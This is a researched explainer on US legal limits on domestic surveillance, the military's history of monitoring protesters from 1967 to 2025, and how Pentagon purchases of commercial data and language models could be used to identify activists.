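# Military AI and domestic surveillance: how the use of commercial AI to monitor activists and protesters has been reported and challenged

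## The rules on watching Americans

Domestic surveillance is a government's monitoring of people inside its own country. In the United States, soldiers, FBI agents, immigration officers and city police all do some of it, and private companies do similar work for clients. Much of it now relies on commercial AI, which is AI sold by private companies. These products include software that recognizes faces or scans social media, and large language models, which are trained on vast amounts of text and can summarize and draw inferences from unstructured material. Agencies also buy commercially available information, which is data anyone can buy, such as phone locations and browsing records.

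Military use of AI for domestic surveillance drew wide public attention in 2026 through a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's language model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop a contract term that ruled out mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon's chief technology officer answered that law and Pentagon policy already barred such surveillance, according to *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, published by Just Security, a national security law site. Whether that is true depends on constitutional law, statutes, a presidential order and internal Pentagon directives, and the rules differ a great deal depending on who is doing the surveillance.

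### What the Constitution protects

The First Amendment protects speech, the press, religion, peaceful assembly and the right to petition the government. Its text does not mention association, but the Supreme Court has recognized a right to join with others since 1958, when it stopped Alabama from forcing the NAACP, a civil rights group, to hand over its membership list. So a person may march, chant, carry an offensive sign and belong to an unpopular organization. The amendment does not protect violence or incitement to imminent lawbreaking, and a city can set reasonable rules on when and where a march takes place. The amendment also does not plainly stop an official from watching a march from the sidewalk.

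The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Police normally need a warrant to search a house or the contents of a phone, and a judge issues one only on probable cause, meaning good reason to think the search will turn up evidence of a crime. To decide what counts as a search, courts since 1967 have looked mainly at whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Someone marching down a main street in daylight generally has none, so an officer can photograph the march without a warrant.

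The third-party doctrine is the main exception to the warrant rule and the one that matters most for AI. Under it, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for records they give to a business. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine in the 1970s, in cases about bank records and dialed phone numbers, reasoning that customers take the risk that a company will pass on their information. Phones now produce a far more detailed account of their owners' lives than those records did, and companies hold most of it. The Court has narrowed the doctrine for phone location records in *Carpenter* (2018) and *Chatrie* (2026), but agencies maintain that those rulings do not cover data they buy.

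### Who counts as a U.S. person

These constitutional protections extend beyond citizens, but intelligence agencies sort people by a narrower category, the U.S. person. *Executive Order 12333* (1981), the basic charter for American intelligence work, defines the term. President Ronald Reagan signed the order, and later presidents amended it, most heavily in 2008. A U.S. person is a citizen, a foreigner whom the agency knows to be a permanent resident, an unincorporated group made up substantially of citizens and permanent residents, or a company incorporated in the United States, unless a foreign government directs and controls it. A local protest group will therefore usually qualify as a U.S. person in its own right.

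The order gives no reason for including permanent residents (green-card holders). The usual explanation is that they may live and work in the country indefinitely, and so belong to the national community much as citizens do. The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in 1990, when it tied the Fourth Amendment to people with a sufficient connection to the country. A foreign student on a visa has constitutional rights while in the country but is not a U.S. person, and so lacks the extra protection in the intelligence rules.

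### Military intelligence

*Executive Order 12333* covers the "intelligence community", a fixed list of agencies. Its military members include the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the intelligence branches of the armed services. The list also includes the intelligence arms of the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security, but not Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) or any police department.

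An agency on the list may collect information about U.S. persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved, and only if the information fits one of ten categories. Some categories are narrow, such as information needed to protect someone's safety, but the first covers anything publicly available. The Pentagon's procedures, Manual 5240.01, define "publicly available" to include what the public can get by subscription or purchase, so data that agencies buy can fall into this category.

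The order sets some firm limits. No agency may collect foreign intelligence inside the country to learn about the domestic activities of U.S. persons. Only the FBI may physically follow a U.S. person inside the country, with a few exceptions, such as an agency following its own employees or job applicants. Agencies must use the least intrusive technique feasible, and they may not secretly join an American organization except under approved procedures.

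These rules were still in effect in 2026. The Pentagon's manual dates from August 2016, and *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's official index, showed no changes to it as of July 2026. The department also listed a September 2024 directive on intelligence activities and help to law enforcement. Ordinary people cannot enforce any of these rules, because the executive order expressly creates no legal rights against the government.

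### Soldiers who are not in intelligence

A separate, stricter rule covers the rest of the military. Directive 5200.27, the Department of Defense's *Acquisition of Information Concerning Persons and Organizations* (1980), bars Defense personnel from collecting, processing or storing information on people with no tie to the department unless a listed mission makes it essential. The missions are protecting defense personnel and property, vetting people for jobs and clearances, and helping civil authorities with a civil disturbance. The Secretary or Under Secretary of the Army must approve collection for civil disturbances in advance, and may do so only when there is a distinct threat of disorder beyond what state and local police can handle.

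The directive also prohibits gathering information on a person or group solely because of "lawful advocacy of measures in opposition to Government policy". Personnel may not attend a demonstration to gather information without approval from the secretary or under secretary of their service, unless a local commander judges that a threat is direct and immediate and has no time to seek approval. Commanders who use that exception must report it at once. Computerized data banks on unaffiliated people need approval from a senior Pentagon official. Units must destroy what they collect within 90 days unless a law or special authorization allows them to keep it.

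Inside the United States, the directive protects unaffiliated persons of any nationality, so it covers the foreign student who falls outside the intelligence definition. The rule is broad but has two large gaps. It exempts the department's intelligence components, and an official can sign off on exceptions to most of its bans. The directive is the main limit on ordinary soldiers' files about civilians, and it predates the commercial internet. The Department of War still listed the 1980 text, without amendments, in August 2026.

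### Troops as police

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 restricts the actions troops may take more than the information they may have. It makes using the armed forces to enforce the law a crime unless, in the American Civil Liberties Union's (ACLU) summary, the Constitution or Congress expressly authorizes it. The best-known exception is the Insurrection Act. The ban does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command, but it does once the president takes them into federal service. The Pentagon applies the Act through Instruction 3025.21, on support to civilian police, which the Department of War still listed in September 2026. Under that instruction, troops helping the police generally may not surveil individuals or work undercover. But federal law lets the military pass on information it comes across in its normal operations.

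Courts have tested the Act since June 2025, when President Trump sent 4,000 Guard soldiers and 700 Marines to Los Angeles. In California's lawsuit, the court at first held that the state had not shown a likely violation of the Act, according to Breyer (2025), the federal judge in the case. After a trial, Breyer ruled in September 2025 that the deployment had violated it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the West Coast, paused that order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Can’t Deploy National Guard in Los Angeles, Judge Says*.

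Two later rulings addressed whether the president could call up the Guard at all. In December 2025 the Supreme Court refused, 6 to 3, to let troops deploy in Chicago (Bloomberg Government, *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago*, 2025). *Supreme Court Won't Let Trump Deploy National Guard in Illinois* (Richardson, 2025) quotes the majority's observation that the president had not invoked any statutory exception to the Act. In October 2026 a divided Ninth Circuit panel held that the president had lacked authority for the Los Angeles deployment (Law360, *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*). Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, called the ruling an important decision on whether courts can review such uses of emergency power.

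The administration still wants a wider role for troops. In September 2026 the Justice Department issued a memo defending military arrests of migrants, according to Cushing and Masnick in *posse comitatus*, a critical collection of posts on the technology site Techdirt. The administration had already declared large areas around bases near the Mexican border military zones, where soldiers could arrest intruders.

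### The FBI, Homeland Security and the police

Civilian agencies have more freedom to monitor Americans, because investigating people at home is their job. The Attorney General's 2008 guidelines for the FBI's domestic work let agents open an "assessment", a low-level inquiry, without specific evidence of wrongdoing, provided they have an authorized purpose and do not act solely on the basis of First Amendment activity. The Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office works under Executive Order 12333, while ICE and the border agency operate as law enforcement, and the order does not restrict authorized law enforcement.

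The Privacy Act of 1974 bars all federal agencies, including the Pentagon, from keeping records of how citizens and permanent residents exercise First Amendment rights, unless a statute or the person allows it, or the record is pertinent to an authorized law enforcement activity. For an agency that does only law enforcement, that last exception can remove most of the restriction.

City and state police are bound by the same First and Fourth Amendments, plus any state, city or department rules, which vary widely. Since 1985, New York City's police have followed court-supervised guidelines on investigating political activity, which resulted from a lawsuit by activists. Many departments have no comparable rules. A federal regulation also bars police databases funded by certain federal grants from keeping intelligence files on people unless officers reasonably suspect them of a crime.

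### How a foreign link changes the rules

All these protections assume the activity is domestic. If the government can claim a foreign connection, it gains other powers. The executive order defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organizations or persons, or of international terrorists. If the State Department designates a European group as a terrorist organization, and an American protest group once shared a stage with it or sent it money, an analyst can describe research into the American group as research into a foreign terrorist network. The ban on collecting foreign intelligence to learn about Americans' domestic activities still applies, but it depends on the purpose of the collection, which outsiders can rarely check.

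Just Security argues that the administration has been creating such openings. It cites terrorism designations of alleged antifa affiliates in Europe and of Palestinian nonprofits, along with NSPM-7, the September 2025 presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism. The argument is about what the Pentagon could do, and the article documents no case in which the Pentagon has used such a link against an American protest group. The more intrusive methods are also still harder to use. If a technique would require a warrant in a criminal case, the Attorney General must find probable cause that it targets a foreign power or its agent. Reading public posts or buying data requires no such finding.

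### Why these rules are hard to enforce in court

A person who sues must have standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. People can hardly prove such an injury from secret surveillance when they do not know whether they were watched. In 2013 the Supreme Court denied standing to lawyers and journalists who feared that the government was intercepting their calls with foreign contacts, because they could not show that interception was certainly impending.

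The harm that protesters most often describe is the chilling effect, in which people give up lawful speech or protest because they fear being watched or punished. The harm is real, but in *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), a case about Army monitoring, the Supreme Court held that a chilling effect alone does not give plaintiffs standing to sue. Plaintiffs do better when they can point to something visible, such as a lost visa, an arrest or a leaked file.

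### One protest, four watchers

Suppose a few hundred people march peacefully from a city park to a federal building to protest immigration raids. The organizer holds a green card, and four people are filming from the sidewalk.

The first is an Army sergeant from a nearby base who works outside intelligence. Directive 5200.27 applies, so the sergeant needs approval from the Army's secretary or under secretary, except in an emergency, which the local commander must report. The purpose must also fit a mission the directive lists, such as protecting the base from a threat, and monitoring opposition to raids is not listed. The base must normally destroy the footage within 90 days. If a fight breaks out, the sergeant can call the police but generally cannot act as a police officer. An Army intelligence analyst would be covered by *Executive Order 12333* instead of the directive. The order would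 forbid following the organizer home but could allow reading the organizer's public posts for an authorized intelligence purpose.

The second, an FBI agent, needs an authorized purpose, such as a tip that someone plans to bring a weapon, and cannot open an inquiry just because of the marchers' views. With that purpose, the agent may film, follow the organizer and keep notes, but needs a warrant to read the organizer's private messages.

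A city police officer standing next to the agent can film everything in public view without suspecting anyone. State and local rules determine how long the department keeps the video and whether it may run faces through recognition software, but some places have no such rules.

The fourth works for a security firm hired by the building's owner. The Constitution restrains governments, so it binds the firm only if the firm is acting for one. Trespass, stalking and wiretapping laws apply, and a few states, such as Illinois, limit the collection of face scans. Otherwise the firm can keep the video for as long as it likes, identify the people in it and sell the result. The FBI and the police could then buy it, probably without a warrant. Buying it would be harder for the sergeant's unit, because Directive 5200.27 restricts acquiring information on civilians and has no exception for information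 that is for sale.

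## Military monitoring of protesters, 1967 to 2025

The U.S. military has watched peaceful protesters at home. In the late 1960s Army intelligence kept files on at least 100,000 civilians. Two later cases were much smaller. After 2001 a Pentagon database collected reports on antiwar meetings, and in 2020 National Guard aircraft filmed the protests over the killing of George Floyd. In these cases the military used informants, newspaper clippings, early computers and airborne cameras. The record of the 2025 deployments to American cities is thinner, with no documented use of commercial AI against protesters.

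### The Army's files on civilians

Army intelligence had monitored American political groups on and off since the First World War. The effort grew sharply after the summer of 1967, when President Lyndon Johnson sent federal troops into Detroit to help put down riots. Army leaders decided that they needed information to plan better for the next riot.

The Supreme Court later summarized the government's account of the system. Agents read newspapers, attended public meetings and took information from local police. They noted who sponsored a meeting, who spoke, roughly how many people came and whether disorder broke out. Their reports went to Army intelligence headquarters at Fort Holabird, Maryland, which sent them on to major Army posts and stored them in a computer. Agents also worked undercover, in disguises that Justice William O. Douglas said included press photographer, television newsman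 and student.

Just Security puts the number of agents at 1,500, but the government told the courts that Army intelligence had about 1,000 in its field offices. It said they spent 94 percent of their time on other work, mainly background checks for security clearances. On the government's figures, the protest work took the equivalent of about 60 full-time agents.

The Army's files are better evidence of the scale of its monitoring than the estimate of 100,000 civilians. *Army Surveillance of Civilians* (1972), a report by the staff of the Senate Subcommittee on Constitutional Rights, found that virtually every major Army unit in the country had its own collection of files. One headquarters in Texas reported the equivalent of more than 120,000 file cards on "personalities of interest". The staff called their estimate of 100,000 a guess, because they had seen only some of the files and had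 to allow for duplicates and dead people.

Some of the files were "mug books", which paired a person's photograph with their address, occupation, arrest record and affiliations. Others described people's finances, sex lives and psychiatric histories. One command's computer recorded that one person sat on an ACLU board and that a college dean opposed the war. In 1969 the Army finished a $2.7 million war room under the Pentagon, where a computer printed lists of recent and expected protests. The list for October 15, 1969, covered 177 events, and the Senate staff remarked that no demonstration was "too peaceful or legal to be included".

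The targets came from across the political spectrum. In *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence Activities named the NAACP, the National Organization for Women and Business Executives to End the War in Vietnam, along with two groups on the right, the John Birch Society and Young Americans for Freedom. The committee counted about as many files on organizations as on people.

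At least two of the Army's data banks could cross-reference people, organizations and incidents. An analyst could, in principle, look up a march and find its sponsors and their other activities. The subcommittee's staff could not determine why the Army wanted this feature, and they warned that much of the underlying information was incomplete or wrong. Current worries about AI surveillance also involve software combining scattered, mostly harmless facts into a profile.

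### Exposure, findings and new rules

The public learned of the program in January 1970, when Christopher Pyle, a former Army captain who had taught at the Army's intelligence school, described it in the *Washington Monthly*. Baskir, chief counsel to the Senate subcommittee that investigated, recounts what followed in *Reflections on the Senate Investigation of Army Surveillance* (1974). The Army sent worried members of Congress a long, reassuring letter, and most of them dropped the matter. Senator Sam Ervin of North Carolina, the subcommittee's chairman, noticed that the letter gave no details on any of his sixteen questions, and persisted.

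In December 1970 John O'Brien, a former Army intelligence sergeant, saw an NBC documentary on the program and came forward. He said the Army had targeted about 800 people in Illinois alone, including Senator Adlai Stevenson III and Representative Abner Mikva. The secretary of the Army denied the claims about the politicians after a three-day check. About two months later, in testimony prepared for Ervin's hearings, the Pentagon admitted the Army had found a file on Stevenson.

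The Pentagon then resisted declassifying the subcommittee's staff report for more than a year. When Ervin threatened a Senate resolution, a Pentagon lawyer read the report in an hour and a quarter and cleared it.

The staff's main impression was of the files' "utter uselessness", and the Army's own general counsel had called them "the most worthless damn things" he had ever seen. Ervin thought the officers had carried over ideas from fighting insurgencies abroad and had come to presume that revolutionary groups were behind the civil rights and antiwar movements. He did not think they had acted from malice. Pentagon civilians had given the officers vague orders and had no routine way to check the results. Just Security describes the program as a use of foreign intelligence for domestic politics. The Senate's evidence supports a somewhat different reading, since the Army's official reason was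 to prepare for riots at home, while the officers' habits of mind came from foreign intelligence.

The Army began tightening its rules while Ervin was still asking questions. It promised to report only on violence, or a high risk of violence, that the police and the National Guard could not control, to keep those reports out of computers, and to destroy them within 60 days. In 1971 the Pentagon extended limits to all the services in the first version of Directive 5200.27.

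Ervin wanted a law making military surveillance of civilians a crime. At hearings in 1974, a Pentagon official objected that the bill might infringe the military's First Amendment rights. Congress never passed the bill, so the limits on ordinary soldiers still rest on a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

### Laird v. Tatum

Soon after Pyle's first article, the ACLU sued the secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, on behalf of a group of activists. Their complaint relied on the article for its facts. They argued that the monitoring system itself went far beyond the Army's needs and was discouraging people from speaking and organizing, but did not claim that the Army had made them lose a job or threatened them with arrest. A trial judge dismissed the case almost at once. A divided appeals court revived it in 1971, reasoning that the program was already discouraging people and that no better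 chance to test it was likely to arise.

In June 1972 the Supreme Court reversed that ruling, 5 to 4. Chief Justice Warren Burger accepted that a chilling effect can violate the First Amendment, but in the Court's earlier cases the government had ordered, forbidden or required something. One state had refused a lawyer admission to the bar for not answering a question about past associations, and another had made teachers' jobs depend on vague loyalty rules. The activists knew only that the Army was collecting information, and feared what it might do later. "Allegations of a subjective 'chill'", Burger wrote, could not replace a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one. He added that hearing such cases would turn judges into permanent monitors of the executive branch, a job for Congress. He also noted that the activists' lawyer had conceded to the trial judge that these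 clients were not themselves "cowed and chilled" and were speaking for millions of more timid people.

Douglas argued in dissent that no law let the Army watch civilians, and that Congress's power to make rules for the armed forces covered only soldiers. He wrote that courts could hardly ever review surveillance if people had to lose a job or a reputation before suing. Justice William Brennan, in a narrower dissent, argued that the plaintiffs had a personal stake because the Army's records named most of them or their organizations, and so were entitled to try to prove their case, even if they might fail.

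Burger and Brennan disagreed about whether having a government file on a person injures that person in itself. Brennan thought the file was enough to bring a case, while Burger thought the government also had to have done something to the person or be about to.

Justice William Rehnquist, who had recently left the Justice Department, cast the deciding vote. The ACLU recounts that he had spoken out against the plaintiffs' argument while at the department, yet he refused to withdraw from the case.

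The Court did not rule that the program was legal, although a photo caption in the Free Speech Center's encyclopedia entry *Laird v. Tatum* says that it upheld the program. Burger wrote that people with a concrete injury from military intrusion could still sue. The program could have caused such injuries, since Ervin had concluded that the Army copied unverified protest reports into the files of people seeking security clearances, which put their jobs at risk.

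*Laird* still obstructs surveillance suits because it requires plaintiffs to show harm before discovery, the stage at which a court can make the other side hand over documents. People who suspect secret monitoring usually need those documents to find out what happened to them. Baskir notes that the majority relied heavily on government claims that the plaintiffs disputed and that no trial had tested. In 2007 a federal appeals court used reasoning similar to *Laird*'s to dismiss the ACLU's challenge to warrantless wiretapping by the National Security Agency.

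Monitoring is hardest to notice when agencies use public or purchased information, because reading a post or buying a data set has no witness, as a house search does. The appeals court in *Laird* remarked that, as far as anyone had shown, the Army had gathered only what a good newspaper reporter could.

### TALON, 2001 to 2007

After the September 11 attacks, the Pentagon again began storing reports about civilians, this time to catch terrorists scouting military sites. Air Force investigators had created a form called the Threat and Local Observation Notice, or TALON, for a neighborhood-watch program in 2001, and the Pentagon extended it to the whole department in 2003. Service members and concerned citizens could report anything suspicious, and the Pentagon stored the reports without verifying them in a database at one of its agencies, the Counterintelligence Field Activity.

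In December 2005 NBC News obtained a 400-page Pentagon list of more than 1,500 "suspicious incidents". The list included nearly four dozen antiwar meetings or protests, according to Fox News, and some were held far from any military site. One entry treated a small group in Lake Worth, Florida, as a threat. The group was planning to protest against recruiters in high schools. In *No Real Threat* (2007), the ACLU objected that the Pentagon was keeping information on peaceful groups.

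The Department of Defense Inspector General, in *The Threat and Local Observation Notice (TALON) Report Program* (2007), examined 1,131 reports that the agency had deleted from a database of about 13,000. Of these, 263 concerned protests, and 92 of the protest reports identified U.S. persons. The inspector general cited 75 protest reports that involved arrests, violence or other criminal conduct as proof of the system's value. The other 188 protest reports, about seven in ten, recorded no such conduct. Because the agency chose which reports to delete, the sample cannot be used to estimate how common protest reports were in the whole database.

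The inspector general found the collection legal because the reports served one of the missions in Directive 5200.27, protecting the military's people and property. But the agency had broken the directive's 90-day limit on keeping such information, partly because its software could not flag reports that were about U.S. persons or due for review, and analysts could not delete reports themselves. The inspector general could not check whether the military's Northern Command had obeyed the same limit, because the command had deleted all its TALON reports without archiving them.

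In March 2006 the Pentagon restricted TALON to possible international terrorism. "There were some errors there, but we corrected these errors," a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times. A year later the Pentagon's intelligence chief asked to end the program, citing its weak results and its image in Congress and the media. The Pentagon closed the database in September 2007.

### Aircraft over the 2020 protests

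In early June 2020, after George Floyd's death in Minneapolis police custody, Air National Guard crews flew seven missions over protests in Minneapolis, Phoenix, Washington, D.C., and El Dorado County, California. They used the RC-26B, a small propeller plane fitted with video and infrared cameras. Concerns from Defense Secretary Mark Esper and other officials prompted an investigation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force IG*.

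The Air Force Inspector General concluded in *RC-26B Operations 1 - 4 June 2020* (2020) that the crews had not collected personal information. The cameras could show buildings, roads and the basic features of vehicles, but not a person's face, race or gender. The planes carried no equipment for intercepting phones or radios. Crews did not track individuals, though the Inspector General acknowledged a risk that they could have.

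Nobody had obtained the defense secretary's permission, which was required to use an intelligence aircraft for another purpose. Officials at the National Guard Bureau, which coordinates the state Guards, mistakenly believed that the RC-26B did not count as an intelligence aircraft. The investigators blamed much of that mistake on vague Pentagon policies. They found no evidence that the president, the defense secretary or the secretary of the Army knew of the flights over Washington, D.C., until the press reported them. The D.C. Guard had not asked for the planes.

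The military broke its own rules on permission for the flights, but the evidence does not support the fear that it was identifying protesters from the air. This is reassuring largely because of the limits of the cameras used in 2020, and would be less so with sharper cameras or software that follows a figure from frame to frame. The inspector general recommended clearer rules and better training, and asked Guard finance officers to review the federal money spent on the flights.

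### The 2025 deployments

In 2025 President Trump sent more than 8,000 National Guard troops and Marines to six cities to police protests, according to Just Security. That description fits Los Angeles, where protesters were opposing immigration raids, better than Washington, D.C., where Trump cited a "public safety emergency". According to NPR's *'It embarrasses me to be involved'* (2026), the Washington deployment was Trump's largest and longest on American soil and was still running in August 2026.

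The clearest evidence of monitoring comes from internal documents that the Guard mistakenly emailed to the *Washington Post* in September 2025. They were daily assessments by the Guard's public affairs staff of news coverage and social media reaction to the troops in Washington. Alex Horton, the *Post* reporter who covered them, told NPR in an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that their purpose was to show commanders how people saw the mission. The Daily Beast reported that the assessments described alarm among residents and shame among veterans and troops, and that a Guard official had confirmed the documents were authentic.

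Companies and government press offices routinely do this kind of media monitoring. The published accounts describe summaries of opinion, with no sign of files on the people who posted. Still, a military organization was reading what Americans wrote about a disputed deployment, and the public found out only because of a mistake. The Legal Defense Fund (2025), a civil rights organization, cited the *Post*'s story in a brief in the lawsuit over the Washington deployment.

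The court rulings on the deployments concern whether the president could send the troops and what the troops did on the streets. In Los Angeles, the trial judge found that the deployment broke the Posse Comitatus Act because soldiers worked on perimeters, traffic blockades and crowd control. In November 2025 a federal judge held that the Washington deployment was probably unlawful too, but an appeals court let the troops stay during the government's appeal and heard arguments in October 2026. None of these rulings decided whether the military may monitor protesters or their social media posts.

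Published accounts of the Guard's assessments don't mention any AI tool, and no other evidence has emerged that troops in the 2025 deployments used commercial AI to monitor protests or public opinion. This is weak evidence that they didn't, since the assessments themselves became public only through a misdirected email. The military's purchases of commercial data and Army research on forecasting protest are better evidence of its interest in such tools.

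## Pentagon purchases of Americans' data and what AI adds

The Pentagon buys commercial data that includes records of Americans, as several of its agencies have confirmed. No published evidence shows the military using that data to follow protesters, but it could let an analyst work out who attended a march without a judge's approval. Language models can now do much of the reading and sorting that used to make such work slow.

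### How one phone record reaches an analyst

Suppose a woman on her way to a rally checks a free, ad-supported weather app that she has allowed to see her location. While the screen loads, the app asks an advertising exchange, an automated marketplace for ad space, to find an advertiser. The request usually includes the phone's advertising ID (a code that identifies the device without naming its owner), the app's name, the time and often the phone's coordinates. The exchange sends these details to many advertising firms at once, and they have a fraction of a second to bid. The winner shows her an ad, but the losing bidders also receive the details, and some keep them.

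Data brokers buy such records from firms in the advertising market. Some also pay app makers to add code that sends locations straight to the broker. The broker pools billions of location points, combining the weather app's record with those from other apps on the same phone. A contractor licenses the pool, adds a searchable map and sells subscriptions to government agencies. An analyst can then draw a line around the rally, list the phones that were inside it and see where each went afterward. The list has no names, but the house where a phone stays every night usually identifies its owner.

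*Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance* (Bang and Gallagher, 2026) reports that U.S. agencies, including the Defense Department, have bought location and browsing data from brokers who repackage information from advertising marketplaces. Government officials have confirmed the outline of this trade.

### What the military has bought

The first detailed account came in November 2020, when the technology site Motherboard reported that U.S. Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's elite units, had bought location data from ordinary phone apps. The story became known for a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. The command licensed a tracking tool called Locate X from a contractor, Babel Street. The prayer app sent its users' locations to a different company, X-Mode, which sold data to defense contractors. Just Security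 says the command bought the prayer app's data, but Motherboard traced that data only to firms that served the military and did not show that the command's own analysts had searched it. The command confirmed that it had bought Locate X and said it used the tool for missions overseas.

In January 2021 the *New York Times* reported on a memo that the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main producer of military intelligence, had written for Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. The agency acknowledged paying for "commercially available geolocation metadata aggregated from smartphones", some of it from phones inside the United States. Its supplier did not separate American phones from foreign ones, so the agency did that itself, kept the American records in a separate database and required special permission to search them. Analysts had received that permission five times in two and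 a half years.

The widest purchase was of internet traffic data. In 2022 Motherboard reported that the Army, the Navy, Cyber Command and a Pentagon security agency had paid at least $3.5 million for access to a tool called Augury, whose supplier adds more than 100 billion records a day. According to Just Security, these records in some cases include people's browsing history and the contents of their communications. Wyden told the Pentagon's inspector general that a whistleblower had complained that the Navy's criminal investigative service, which is not an intelligence agency, was buying and using such data without a warrant.

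The National Security Agency, also part of the Pentagon, confirmed a narrower practice in a letter that Wyden published in January 2024. Its director wrote that the agency bought records of internet connections, including purely domestic ones. These records show which addresses communicated and when, but not the contents. The director added that the agency did not buy location data from phones known to be used in the United States.

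The Pentagon has admitted to buying phone locations and internet records and has partly described its safeguards. It has not disclosed the full scale of its purchases, and Just Security says it has justified them only in the most general terms. The only public figure for how often analysts looked at Americans' locations is five searches, and it covers only the Defense Intelligence Agency in a period that ended almost six years ago. The Pentagon did not answer Bang and Gallagher's questions in March 2026.

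### Does buying avoid the warrant requirement?

Two Supreme Court rulings make it hard for the government to demand the kind of records it buys. In *Carpenter* (2018), a case about a robbery suspect, the Court held that the government needs a warrant to obtain seven days of phone company records showing which cell towers a phone had used.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) extended the protection to much shorter periods. After a man robbed a Virginia credit union in 2019, police got a warrant directing Google to identify phones within 150 meters of the building around the time of the crime. Google gave them three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Six justices agreed that the police had conducted a search, although the data covered at most two hours for each phone. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, wrote that such records would let officers see who attended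 "a gun show, say, or a political rally". The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

Agencies argue that neither ruling affects purchases, because in both cases the law compelled a company to hand over records, while a broker sells them willingly. The Defense Intelligence Agency took this position on *Carpenter* in its 2021 memo. In a 2023 letter to Wyden, the Pentagon's intelligence chief, Ronald Moultrie, added that he knew of no law or court ruling that required a court order for information that foreign adversaries, companies and private individuals could buy just as easily.

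These arguments have some merit. Police do not need a warrant to accept information that a witness volunteers. A ban would also leave rival intelligence services free to buy records that American analysts could not buy. Bang and Gallagher note that government task forces have warned for decades that U.S. intelligence would fall behind if it ignored open sources.

Critics answer that the Fourth Amendment protects the person the records describe, whose privacy suffers equally whether or not the company was willing to hand them over. Just Security argues that what should matter is the collection and analysis of vast amounts of Americans' information, however the government acquires it. Federal law is also inconsistent about voluntary disclosure. A 1986 law generally bars phone and internet companies from voluntarily giving customer records to the government, but it does not cover most data brokers.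 An agency that would need a warrant to get a person's movements from a phone company can buy similar information from a broker.

Both sides can find support in Kagan's opinion. She wrote that the government conducts a search when it "accesses" historical phone locations, which covers buying them, but also that police intrude on privacy when they "demand" the information, which does not. Neither word settles whether buying the data is a search, because the case before the Court involved only a warrant.

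Kagan's reasoning helps the critics more than her wording does. The government had argued that Chatrie gave up his privacy by switching on Google's location feature. Kagan replied that nearly everything people do on a smartphone requires some kind of opt-in, and that opting in does not let companies freely pass their private information to the government. The same reply would apply to the woman with the weather app. Two of Kagan's other points fit purchased data less well. Google logged a phone's position about every two minutes, while advertising records depend on which apps a person opens. Google's users could also consult their location history as a kind of personal journal, but people do not use a broker's files that way.

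Justice Neil Gorsuch, who provided the sixth vote, would drop the reasonable-expectations test. He would ask whether the records are a person's own "papers" or "effects" under the Fourth Amendment, and whether the government searched them. Under that test, a purchase case would probably depend on who owns the record, and a broker has a stronger claim to the data it compiled than Google had to a user's journal.

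The claim that anyone can buy the data is the weakest part of the government's case. Brokers sell large collections by contract, at prices few individuals could pay, and the people in the records generally don't know about the sales. A foreign spy service could buy the same files, which is a reason to regulate the market but does little to show that Americans have no privacy left to protect.

On balance, *Chatrie* has made the agencies' position harder to defend, but the legal question remains open until a court rules on a purchase. That may take years, because agencies rarely need to reveal in court where an investigative lead came from, and people who suspect that the military bought their records face the same standing problem as the activists in *Laird*.

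### The 2024 framework and its gaps

The intelligence agencies have acknowledged the risk themselves. In a 2022 report, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the agencies, found that purchased data was "generally less strictly regulated" and warned that people could misuse it "to pry into private lives", as Bang and Gallagher recount.

In May 2024 the office issued a policy framework for how intelligence agencies, including the military ones, handle commercially available information. An agency must decide whether a data set is "sensitive", based mainly on whether it contains either a "substantial" volume of Americans' personally identifiable information or more than a "de minimis" (trivial) amount of data on Americans' activities that establishes a pattern of life over an extended period. Sensitive data calls for extra safeguards, such as limiting who can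 search it, requiring written justification, or deleting information about U.S. persons.

Just Security mainly objects that each agency applies these tests to itself. The framework does not define "substantial", and it does not list location data as sensitive, even though the Supreme Court, in *Carpenter*, had already required a warrant for phone locations. Each agency also chooses which safeguards to use, and no judge approves the purchase or reviews it later. An agency that bought one day of phone locations for a city could conclude that a single day does not establish a pattern of life over an extended period. It could then treat the set as ordinary data unless the volume of personal information made it sensitive, although one day is enough to list the people at a rally.

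The framework does not address language models either. Some of its safeguards depend on removing names and other identifiers, which protects people less if software can identify them from the remaining data.

General rules on AI have also become less detailed. In 2024, President Joe Biden issued a memorandum and a companion framework on AI in national security. On June 5, 2026, the Trump administration replaced both with a memorandum that requires AI use to respect civil liberties and privacy law but leaves the details to a policy framework planned for September 2026.

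Some specialists think the alarm is overdone. In *AI's mass surveillance problem*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, told Axios that the department had enough policy on AI and autonomous weapons to avoid a regulatory vacuum. He said this early in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, before the administration withdrew the Biden rules.

### What language models add

Intelligence agencies combined data sets long before language models existed. Analysts used platforms such as Palantir's Gotham to link records that shared an identifier, like a name or phone number, and build a pattern of life. In the weather-app example, older software could connect the phone to a house and the house to a property deed.

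That software struggled with material not sorted into fields. A speech at a church meeting, a long comment thread and an informant's typed notes may all concern the same woman without containing her phone number. A language model can read all three, pull out the facts and compare them, so an agency needs fewer people to cover the same material. An analyst can also start with a view rather than a person, and ask for everyone who seems to hold it. Just Security's examples include asking who is likely to join a protest against immigration raids or organize an anti-abortion rally.

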